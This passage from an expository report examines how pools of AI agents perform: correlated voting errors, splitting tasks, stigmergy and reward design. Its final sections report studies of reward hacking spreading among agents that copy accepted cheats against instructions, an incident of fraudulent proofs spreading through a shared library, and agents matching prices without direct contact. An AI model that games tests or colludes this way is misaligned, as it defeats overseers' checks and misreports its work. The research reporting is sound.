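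Shared mistakes make the majority considerably less accurate. If all 101 voters are right or wrong together half the time and vote independently otherwise, the majority is right in 60% of the shared cases and 98% of the others, or about 79% overall. The shared-error correlation ρ in this example is 0.5. The table shows the majority's accuracy in this and other cases, all with voters who are right 60% of the time.

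| Voters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 72% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 90% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 92% | 80% |

Researchers often express correlation as an effective number of voters. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which N voters count as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large N becomes, the result stays below 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) draws the same conclusion for models that act as judges: if their errors are positively correlated, adding judges cannot add independent evidence without limit. The formula describes how much the vote total varies, though, and not how often the majority is right. It puts the 101 voters with a ρ of 0.5 at about two independent voters, yet it would take about 15 independent voters to match their 79% accuracy.

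The effect on accuracy also depends on where the correlation comes from. Copies of one model answer each question independently, but they tend to fail on the same questions because some are harder for that model. With enough copies, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. For example, a model might be right three times out of four on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Its average accuracy would be 60%, and voting would raise it to about 80%. If it instead always answered the same 60% of questions correctly, voting would not improve its accuracy. When a question has many possible answers and the wrong ones are scattered, the right one can win with well under half the votes.

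The shuffling in von Neumann's restoring stage keeps the lines independent of one another. He warned that without it, a machine with feedback may store its mistakes and perpetuate them. He also conceded that a constant, independent error probability ε is unrealistic, but he left the more realistic case unsolved.

### When layers of voting beat one strong agent

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) considers two limits on a pool in addition to shared errors: the size of the context window and the loss of information in messages. An agent with a context window of 100,000 tokens can read at most 50 messages of 2,000 tokens each. A larger pool has to work as a tree, in which each agent combines a few messages and passes its conclusion up to the next layer. Liu and colleagues prove that an agent able to read everything could do at least as well as any such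 tree, so a hierarchy is useful only because of limits like the context window.

In their main model, the agents vote on a yes-or-no question. The theory measures an agent's lead over chance on a scale from 0, for guessing, to 1, for perfect accuracy, so an accuracy of 60% is a lead of 0.2. When the lead is small, a majority vote multiplies it by a factor g, which is 1.5 for three independent voters and 1.875 for five. Sending a message multiplies it by a fidelity γ, which is at most 1 and improves with longer messages. With probability ρ the voters in a group all share one outcome, and then the vote adds nothing. Each layer of the tree therefore multiplies a small lead by

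α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × g)

If α is greater than 1, a weak lead grows from layer to layer until it levels off. If α is 1 or less, the lead shrinks, and a deep enough tree does no better than guessing. For three independent voters, the threshold is a γ of 2/3, meaning that one message in six reverses the vote. Von Neumann's majority organ has the same limit. With a ρ of 0.5, the threshold drops to one message in ten.

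A tree that passes this test may still be a poor use of tokens, because the same budget could let one agent think longer. Liu and colleagues assume that a single agent's lead grows as its budget raised to a power β. The tree's lead grows as the number of agents raised to a power s, where s = log α / log b and b is the fan-in. The tree's lead can outgrow the single agent's only if s is greater than β. Even then, the budget must be large enough to cover the messages, and the advantage may disappear once the tree levels off.

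For example, if β is 0.3, a tenfold budget doubles a single agent's lead. A tree with a fan-in of five, perfect messages and independent errors has an s of 0.39, so ten times as many agents multiply its lead by about 2.5. If ρ is 0.3 and γ is 0.9, s drops to 0.23 and the factor to 1.7, so a larger budget helps the single agent more. Liu and colleagues also prove that s cannot exceed one half in a tree of this kind. On tasks where extra thinking helps a single agent more than that, a majority-voting tree cannot catch up by adding agents.

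Liu and colleagues tested the theory on simulated trees with a fan-in of five and a γ of 0.6. These switched from strengthening the signal to losing it at a ρ of about 0.24, as the formula predicts. But the simulated votes followed the theory's assumptions, so the test checks the mathematics and provides little evidence about language models. Real messages contain much more than a yes or a no, and ρ may differ from layer to layer. The researchers offer the theory as a way to find out what limits a pool's performance, and do not expect precise forecasts from it.

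### How alike models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the two answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would mark good models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

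These percentages differ from ρ, which measures whether models fail on the same questions. They still matter for voting, because wrong answers can outvote a right one only if enough of them match. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a vote among them may catch a smaller share of those mistakes.

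Two later studies measured the effect on pools directly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a selector that always picked the right answer when any model gave it would have scored well above the best model.

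*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7. Repeated estimates by the same model scattered independently around a shared error on each question, so averaging them removes the scatter but not the shared error.

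The evidence is divided on whether mixing models from different families lowers ρ. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed in their errors more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm. Those differences are small compared with the agreement between unrelated models. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found no increase from shared origins. For models with a common pre-training lineage, errors coincided 10.3 points more than independence would predict, compared with 11.6 points more for models without one. The Fermi study could not distinguish families either. Evaluators therefore have to measure the ρ of a mixed pool rather than infer it from the models' families.

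Measuring the correlations between agents' errors makes a pool's performance easier to predict than accuracy scores alone do. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes by 28 models on four sets of yes-or-no questions. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations on half of the questions, then predicted how serious the mistakes of whole committees would be on the other half. Predictions that assumed independent errors accounted for 84% of the variation between committees, and predictions that included the correlations accounted for 97%.

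### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of a model can also behave alike when there is no right answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group of agents each had to make something impressive, over half chose either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

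These choices show that 30 agents may have much less variety, in Ashby's sense, than their number suggests. They do not show how often copies fail together on questions with a right answer, because none of the choices is an error. Low variety is harmless when the agents vote on a question that the model usually gets right. It is a handicap when they are supposed to explore different possibilities, and it can be harmful when the best choice for each agent depends on what the others do. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players gain by cooperating but each can gain more by betraying a cooperative partner. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

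The experiments created ideal conditions for such conformity because the agents shared a model, had similar prompts and had little history of their own. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. A test that uses fresh copies with a single prompt could therefore underestimate a pool whose members have different instructions, tools and memories.

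## Splitting a task among agents

Repeated attempts and voting give several agents the same work, but a pool can also give each agent a different part of the job. It then matters less that copies of a model reason alike, because their instructions already differ. The result depends much more on whether the job can be divided into pieces that agents can finish separately.

### Ashby's wheels

Ashby (1960), in *Design for a Brain*, uses a set of spinning wheels to show how much depends on this. Each wheel has the letters A and B around its rim and stops at one of them by chance. The aim is to get every wheel to show an A. Suppose there are ten wheels, each equally likely to stop at A or B.

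If a player spins all ten wheels together and respins them all until every wheel shows an A at once, success takes 2^10, or 1,024, trials on average. If the player instead spins one wheel until it shows an A and then moves on to the next, each wheel takes two spins on average and the whole set takes 20. The quickest method is to spin all ten, then keep respinning only the wheels that don't yet show an A. About half of the remaining wheels succeed each time, so this takes about 5 trials.

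The differences grow with the number of wheels. With 1,000 wheels and one trial per second, starting from scratch each time would take about 3 × 10^291 centuries. Working through the wheels one by one would take 33 minutes, and spinning them in parallel would take about 11 seconds.

Starting from scratch takes 10,240 individual spins for ten wheels, while each of the other two methods takes 20. Keeping each success cuts the work by a factor of about 500, and one player can do that alone. Spinning the wheels side by side shortens the wait from 20 trials to 5 but doesn't reduce the number of spins. Similarly, an agent that saves each finished part of a program before starting the next already gets the larger benefit, and adding agents only shortens the wait.

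Both savings disappear if the wheels can't succeed separately. Suppose bolts join them into two blocks of five, so that spinning one wheel again disturbs the other four. Each block comes up all As once in 32 trials, and even with both blocks spinning side by side, success takes about 48 trials instead of 5. How long the job takes depends largely on the size of the largest block that has to come right all at once. In software, two functions that rely on the same data format can form such a block, since a repair to one may break the other. Ashby thought this kind of separation was essential to learning too, and in 1956 he recorded in his journal a proof that a system which builds up adaptations bit by bit must have separate learning parts.

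### What a split relieves and what it costs

The most obvious limit on a single agent is its context window. An agent with a window of 200,000 tokens can't take in a million tokens of contracts at once, but five agents can read a fifth each. Splitting a job may also reduce oversights, since an agent checking forty requirements has more chances to miss one than an agent checking four. Several agents working at the same time can also finish sooner.

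One agent can overcome much of the first two limits by working in batches. It reads some of the contracts, writes notes, clears its context and starts on the next batch. Only saving time strictly requires several agents working at once.

The first drawback of splitting a task is that the agents' messages leave out information. If each of the five readers sends a report of 2,000 tokens, whoever combines the reports sees 10,000 tokens, or 1% of the original text. If a clause in one reader's contract contradicts a clause in another's, neither reader has any reason to think its clause is important. Both may leave it out, and whoever combines the reports would then miss the contradiction.

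Agents that change shared work can also overwrite or contradict one another, and an agent that needs another agent's result has to wait for it. Exchanging messages helps prevent these problems but takes time and tokens. Five agents form 10 pairs that might need to communicate, while 80 agents form 3,160. Routing all messages through an orchestrator reduces this to one link per agent, but the orchestrator then has to fit them all into its context window.

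### How much faster a pool can be

Long before language models, computer engineers asked how much faster a task runs when it is split among processors. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) defended single processors against enthusiasm for joining many together, partly because real computations involve data management that is hard to divide. The formula now called Amdahl's law can be derived from this argument in a few steps.

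Let the time that one agent needs for a job be 1, and let q be the share of the work that several agents can do at the same time. The remaining share, 1 − q, takes just as long however many agents there are. With n agents, the divisible part takes q/n, so the whole job takes (1 − q) + q/n. The speedup is the old time divided by the new one:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − q) + q/n)

If 90% of a job can be divided among five agents, the job takes 0.1 + 0.9/5 = 0.28 of the time one agent would need, a speedup of about 3.6. Because the other 10% can't be divided, no number of agents can speed the job up more than tenfold.

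| Agents | 90% divisible | 50% divisible | 20% divisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

The formula assumes that coordination takes no time. If each pair of agents adds even a modest delay, adding agents can slow the job down. Suppose that each pair's exchanges delay the 90% job by 2% of the time one agent would need. Five agents form 10 pairs, which raises the job's time from 0.28 to 0.48 of one agent's time and reduces the speedup to 2.1. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and the job then takes 1.09 times as long as it would take one agent alone.

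### Teams of one to five

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with Amdahl's formula. Each team had one to five agents running on the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, all since superseded). The teams wrote a mathematics library, a program for analysing sales data, or a library for drawing images. Every project consisted of twenty small functions, each with its own file and tests.

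The researchers varied how many of the functions depended on one another. In the highly parallel version, two functions formed a chain in which the second needed the first, and the other eighteen were independent. The mixed version had a chain of ten, and the highly serial version had a chain of sixteen. If each chain is counted as work that can't be divided, q is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, as in the table above.

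In the first experiment, a program divided the functions among the agents before they started and gave each chain to a single agent. The highly parallel projects gained the most from extra agents, the mixed ones less, and the highly serial ones almost nothing. Even on the highly parallel projects, the typical speedup was 2.19, significantly below what the formula allows. The shortfall came mainly from the teams running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini, and Claude's teams did not fall significantly below the formula. The budget-matched comparison in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also bears on the contrast between divisible and sequential work.

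Amdahl's formula is a lenient standard for these projects, because a team could match it and still have wasted time. It assumes that the other agents are idle during the indivisible work, but here they could write independent functions while one agent worked through the chain. If all the functions took equally long, five agents could finish a highly parallel project in the time one agent needs for four functions, a speedup of 5 rather than the formula's 3.6. On the mixed projects, the limit would be 2 rather than 1.7. The experiment supports the idea that dependencies limit speed, but the formula does not give the exact limit for this kind of work.

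In the second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks. The median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organising team took about 14% longer than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' files, and tried to write functions before the functions they relied on existed. The median number of failed tests during the work rose from 4 to 19.

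All this happened even though every agent received a list of the tasks and their owners at the start of each round, and a lock was supposed to stop two agents from editing a file at once. The agents acted simultaneously within each round, so none could see what the others were choosing. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first task in the opening round, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. Copies that think alike are especially prone to such collisions, as with the 18 agents that gave their branches the same name.

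Self-organising teams also sent more messages and spent more rounds without completing anything. One Claude agent said in 13 consecutive rounds that it was still blocked. In a run with Gemini, 45% of the replies contributed nothing, including an idle agent's offer to stand by and cheer on a teammate.

Agents that chose their own tasks coped better with a slow teammate, because faster agents could pick up unfinished work. In the teams with assigned tasks, the slowest agent in a round typically took 2.64 seconds longer than average, compared with 1.42 seconds in the self-organising teams. But this advantage did not make up for the conflicts and the extra talk.

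Mieczkowski and colleagues describe the teams with assigned tasks as centralised, but a program that knew every dependency in advance divided the work for them, without using any tokens. An orchestrator on a real project would have to discover the dependencies itself and would sometimes get them wrong. The experiment therefore compares teams given an accurate plan that took no tokens to produce with teams given no plan. Teams led by an agent might perform anywhere between these two groups, or worse than both.

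The results may also slightly overstate how well self-organising teams performed, because the researchers discarded runs that took too many rounds and repeated them up to twice. All 91 repeat runs were for self-organising teams, 60 of them with GPT-5.2. In both experiments the agents declared when a function was finished, and the software did not check that it passed its tests. The speedups therefore measure how soon the agents considered the work done, whether or not it was correct.

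On highly serial projects, teams with assigned tasks used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent on average, for a speedup of 1.13. Agents with no part in the long chain of dependent tasks soon ran out of work, but they could keep using tokens to read updates and send messages. In self-organising teams, token use rose with the number of agents, but speed did not.

### Eighty agents and one game

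Small functions with fixed specifications are easier to divide than a large project whose parts keep changing. Anthropic studied the harder case by asking swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents in a swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Each swarm worked for 12 hours.

The agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that become part of the game's main version only once someone merges them. The share of pull requests that the agents merged is a rough measure of coordination, because changes that conflict tend to get stuck. Anthropic also measured how much the agents worked on the same files. An agent that worked only on its own files scored zero for code sharing, while one that mostly made small additions to other agents' files scored close to one.

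The share of merged changes fell as the swarms grew, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, their agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and completed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely by avoiding one another. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. This is close to the approach Ashby's wheels example supports, since an agent that has its files to itself can finish them without disturbing anyone else's. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the newest model in the experiment, both merged a high share of their changes and did a fair amount of work on shared files.

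Results differed much more between models than between forms of organisation, which had little effect. Some swarms were told only to form teams and work together. Others had prescribed teams, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers, or a chief executive that assigned the work. A scheme for dividing the work may not help much if the agents can't carry it out. An evaluator who tests one generation of models in a pool also can't assume that the next will coordinate in the same way.

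Although the agents merged their changes successfully, all the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to human players, their interfaces were confusing, and they were hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste and concludes that the models still need a lot of human direction for this kind of work.

Part of the difficulty may be that a game's quality can't be divided among its files. A function that calculates damage in a fight can pass its own tests, but no test of a single file can show whether the fights are fun or the map makes sense. Someone has to play the whole game and then persuade the owners of many files to change them. In terms of the wheels, the agents had split the code into parts that could each succeed separately, but playability could still only succeed as a whole.

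The experiment can't show whether a swarm is better at this than a single agent, because the smallest swarm had 10 members and Anthropic reports no game by an agent working alone. It does show that the number of agents in a pool doesn't reliably predict how much usable work the pool will produce.

### When finishing sooner is a new ability

A single agent could complete the projects in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiments, and its time was the baseline for every speedup. At best, the teams were faster at work their members could already do. For many purposes that speed is a convenience, and someone who can wait will get the same result from one agent with fewer tokens.

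A deadline changes this. A defender who has to repair a fault before an outage spreads gains nothing from an agent that finishes after it has spread, and an intruder may have only hours before someone cuts off their access. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, 90% of it can be divided among agents, and it is due in four hours. One agent would miss the deadline, but by Amdahl's formula five could finish in 2.8 hours, so the pool can do something that none of its members can. If the speedup were 2.19, the five agents would need 4.6 hours and would also miss the deadline.

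Solo evaluations often have time limits as well. A pool might well succeed within the same limit if the solo agent ran out of time while making steady progress on work that divides easily, but adding agents to share the work will hardly help if it ran out of time on a long chain of dependent steps. An evaluator can learn which case applies by recording how long each step took and which earlier results it needed. The chain of dependent steps that takes the longest sets a minimum time for a pool of similar agents, however many there are. The pool's actual time is harder to predict because it also depends on how well the agents coordinate.

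More agents can also attempt a larger job in the same time. If only one of five agents can work for a tenth of the time, and all five work on separate parts for the rest, together they complete 4.6 times as much as one agent would (0.1 + 0.9 × 5). This is Gustafson's law, which Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest testing on teams of agents next. It gives a larger speedup than Amdahl's law because the job is assumed to grow with the number of agents while the time spent on indivisible work stays the same. That assumption may be too optimistic for projects whose parts interact, since the larger swarms in the game experiment merged a smaller share of their changes.

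Jobs that exceed one context window are a less clear-cut case. If a single agent can't store notes or clear its context, splitting the job among several agents can turn certain failure into success, as it did when separate agents each made one move in the Towers of Hanoi. But an agent that could do both could work through the parts in turn. Whether the pool has a new ability therefore depends on the scaffold the evaluator gave the single agent.

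Even an agent with a notebook is at a disadvantage when it has to keep switching between parts of a task. For example, a program of a million tokens might have five parts that each nearly fill a context window, and finding a fault in it might take 20 switches between parts. A single agent has to reload a part at every switch, so it reads about four million tokens. Five agents, each holding one part, read a million tokens between them, plus any messages they exchange. The pool could then be cheaper as well as faster, provided that the messages are short and contain what the other agents need. If one agent has to see two complete parts together to find the fault, neither arrangement will find it without a larger context window or a better way of condensing the code.

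## Coordinating through a shared record or a shared reward

Agents working on different parts of a job need to know what the others are doing. If every pair exchanges messages, there are soon too many, and an orchestrator that handles them all can run out of capacity. In some groups, members instead respond to marks that others have left in a shared place, or adjust to a reward that depends on what the whole group does. Biologists described coordination through marks in the 1950s, and Soviet cyberneticians studied coordination through rewards in the 1960s.

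### Marks that guide the next builder

In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word "stigmergy" to explain how termites rebuild a nest. Each termite seems to ignore the others, yet their work fits together. Grassé proposed that a termite responds to the state of the nest, and that whatever it builds changes what the next termite responds to.

*A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes how termites build pillars in this way. Workers carry soil pellets containing a chemical signal called a pheromone, and at first they drop them at random. Once a heap happens to reach a critical size, its scent attracts more workers, whose pellets make the scent stronger. Where the pillars stand therefore depends on which heaps happen to grow first. The scent also fades, so if there are too few workers, it disappears before the next one passes and no pillar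 forms. Above a certain density of workers, pillars can appear. Someone who tested only small groups would see only scattered pellets.

Marks can also differ in kind rather than in strength. A solitary wasp of the genus *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, and each finished stage prompts the next. When an experimenter made a hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage, the wasp treated the hole as the entrance to a new nest and built a second funnel on top of the first. The wasp made this mistake because it responds only to the present state of the work, but this also means another builder could take over at any stage without knowing what came before.

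### Voting for a reward

The Soviet mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin studied what very simple machines can achieve together when they share no record. His early paper *Certain problems in the behavior of finite automata* (Tsetlin, 1961) appeared under the journal heading "Cybernetics and the regulation theory". Such a machine needs only a single whole number as its memory (Granmo, 2018, *The Tsetlin Machine*). For example, a machine might vote yes or no, with a number from 1 to 5 measuring how firmly it holds its current vote. A reward raises the number by one, up to 5, and a penalty lowers it by one. If a penalty arrives when the number is 1, the machine changes its vote and starts again from 1.

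Tsetlin's best-known game for these machines is the Goore game. A textbook passage in Carleton University's *COMP 5005 Final Project* (2023) describes it with people. Voters who can't see one another vote yes or no in each round, and a referee counts the share of yes votes. That share sets the chance of a reward, which is highest at one target share. The referee then draws a reward or a penalty for each voter separately. The voters don't know the target or the count.

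Suppose there are ten voters, the chance of a reward is 80% when three vote yes, and it falls by 10 percentage points for each vote above or below three. To see why automata settle on three, consider one that has just changed its vote. If the chance of a reward stays at p, and the automaton has m levels of firmness, it keeps the new vote for an average of

(r^m − 1) / (2p − 1) rounds, where r = p / (1 − p)

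With one level, the average stay is 5 rounds when p is 80% and 3.3 rounds when p is 70%. With five levels, it is about 1,700 rounds and 170 rounds. Memory turns a small difference in the chance of reward into a large difference in how long the group stays at a count, so the group soon leaves counts that are rarely rewarded and stays for a long time at the one rewarded most often. Chance determines which three automata end up voting yes. The method requires the best count to earn a reward more than half the time. Below that, adding levels cannot raise the average stay past a certain limit.

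In *Puppets Without Strings*, a popular Soviet account of such collectives, Varshavsky and Pospelov (1988) point out that automata with the simplest memory split evenly between the options, whatever the target. Each automaton is equally likely to be penalized, so the larger group loses more members than the smaller one. In the example, the count would stay around five.

They also conclude that the average reward rises with memory and falls with the number of players. In the example, being one vote off the target in a group of ten cuts an automaton's average stay by 90%. In a group of 1,000 with the same target share, one vote changes the chance of a reward by only 0.1 percentage points and the average stay by about 3%, so each automaton's rewards contain almost no information about its own vote. More memory can make up for this, but the group takes longer to settle, and by then the target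 may have moved. Granmo argues that this growing noise confined Tsetlin's automata to small problems, and offers a different game in which thousands of them can cooperate.

### Which reward should each member get?

Varshavsky and Pospelov give an example with 100 workers who choose between two timber sites. The more crowded a site is, the less each worker there produces. If workers keep what they earn, 80 settle at the first site and 20 at the second. Everyone then earns 272 roubles, and nobody gains by moving. The total would be 12% higher with 51 workers at the first site and 49 at the second. But those at the first site would earn 348 roubles and the others 260, so workers would move back to the first site.

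A common fund, divided equally, removes that temptation and would pay each worker about 305 roubles at the best split of workers between the sites. But it also turns the choice into a Goore game, which has a weakness in large groups because each worker's choice barely changes their own share. When 80 workers are at the first site, one who moves to the second raises the total by about 243 roubles but their own share by only 2.43. If output varies by a few roubles from month to month, no one will notice that gain.

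Wolpert and Tumer, then at NASA, turned this into a general design problem. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) examines which reward each member should pursue so that the whole does well, without a central controller or a detailed model of the system. Part of the answer is that a member's reward should rise whenever its action improves the total. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, which develops the theory, calls such a reward "factored". A reward should also depend mostly on the member's own actions, because otherwise the member can't easily tell what effect its actions had. Private earnings meet this second requirement better, but they lead the timber workers to the wrong split. The common fund rewards the right split, but each worker learns very little from it.

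A difference reward does better on both counts:

reward = total with the member − total without the member

The member cannot change the second term, so it can gain only by raising the total. With 80 workers at the first site, the last to arrive would receive about 21 roubles, because their presence adds only that much. They would receive 264 by moving to the second site. Workers would keep moving until the split reached 51 and 49. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls one version of this the "Wonderful Life Utility", a name that recalls the film in which a man sees what his town would be like without him.

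Someone has to work out what the total would be without the member, which can be hard. In a software project, one could remove an agent's changes and run the tests again. But if two agents have repaired the same fault, removing either repair alone doesn't change the results, so neither gets credit. If a feature needs both agents' work, each gets credit for all of it.

AI agents can fall into the same trap as the timber workers. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

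### Forums, files and repositories

Most pools of language models don't learn from rewards while they work, but they can read and write shared records. A failing test in a code repository works much like the wasp's unfinished funnel. An agent that finds it repairs the code, and the next agent finds a different test failing. A forum thread is more like the termites' heap, since replies attract attention and more replies. A shared record also reduces the number of messages agents need to send, because an agent can post a discovery once for all the others to read.

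This works only if one agent leaves the mark before the next decides, so it could not help the self-organising teams studied by Mieczkowski and colleagues, whose members all chose at the same time.

Agents can coordinate through marks in a shared record even when nobody wants them to. In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. After Anthropic removed every direct channel of communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. An evaluator who wants independent attempts therefore has to separate the agents' working environments as well as block their messages.

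### Forty-five agents and fifteen projects

Anthropic's vulnerability search, published in August 2026, measured what a pool of agents with a shared forum could find. Forty-five agents, each with its own virtual machine, received the same prompt to look for vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit) in 15 open-source software projects. All could post on the forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that had no forum and searched parts of the code assigned to them in advance.

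With the model Mythos Preview, the pool found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The pool found 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents. A pool running on another model, Opus 4.8, found 41 vulnerabilities.

The threefold advantage is misleading because the two groups did not search the same code. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core directories, and about half of the pool's finds were outside them. Within the core directories, Anthropic considers the yield per token comparable. Dividing half of the pool's finds by its whole budget gives about 5 per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents. This calculation is crude because the pool spent some of its tokens outside the core directories. The independent agents also made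 only 21 finds, so chance could easily account for the difference.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that coordination makes a search more efficient, but the two arrangements did find different sets of vulnerabilities. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the pool missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary.

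A small overlap would mean less if two runs of the same method also overlapped little, which is likely when much remains to be found. The pool found 12 of the other group's 21 vulnerabilities, or 57%. If it also found 57% of the vulnerabilities that agents like these could find in the core directories, its roughly 133 finds there would imply a total of about 230. The real number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the easier vulnerabilities. Neither group had come close to finding everything, and the pool was still finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. A second run of independent agents would have shown how much of the difference between the groups was due to chance.

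The pool also chose its own targets, concentrating on places where it expected vulnerabilities to be easy to find. Its members built tools and came to specialise in particular types of vulnerability, even though they all started with the same prompt. This contrasts with the 18 agents that gave their branches the same name. A forum can increase a pool's variety, because an agent that reads what others have already covered has a reason to try something else. The arbiter's rule also favoured variety because, like a difference reward, it gave no credit for a vulnerability that the pool had already reported.

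But Anthropic changed two things at once: it gave the pool a forum and let its agents search anywhere. Independent agents with the same freedom might have found many of the vulnerabilities outside the core directories. Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will come to dominate uncoordinated search. Testing that would require comparing the pool with a group that could also search anywhere but had no forum, with equal budgets for both. The task also suited a pool, because an agent that overlooks a vulnerability does not spoil the other agents' work.

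### When the record preserves a mistake

Termites' scent marks fade unless other workers renew them, but a file stays the same until someone changes it, so agents can keep following old mistakes indefinitely. Suppose a shared file starts with two worked examples, one sound and one faulty. Each new agent picks an entry at random, follows it, and adds its own result to the file. After many agents, the faulty share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is a one in four chance that more than three quarters of the file will be faulty, even though no agent preferred the faulty method. The first few choices largely decide the outcome, as the first heaps do for termites.

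Checking new entries can prevent mistakes from spreading through a shared record, but a bad check makes the problem worse by marking mistakes as approved. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a 2026 incident in which a shared library automatically stored every accepted proof and spread fraudulent ones through the pool of agents.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of copying, with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if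 it passed the faulty test by writing code to suit it.

Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, where any code that had passed the visible tests was labeled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in a planted record. Increasing the number from zero to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% with the older gpt-4.1.

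The record may have encouraged cheating by making it seem permitted, or by showing agents how to do it. The evidence supports both explanations. When lone agents were told that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Rejecting a cheat is therefore not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read it.

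Warnings helped, but when and where they appeared mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that had already been accepted into the record. A note placed in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

Vaid also planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and warnings kept it at 12%. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only written notes (39% against 32%).

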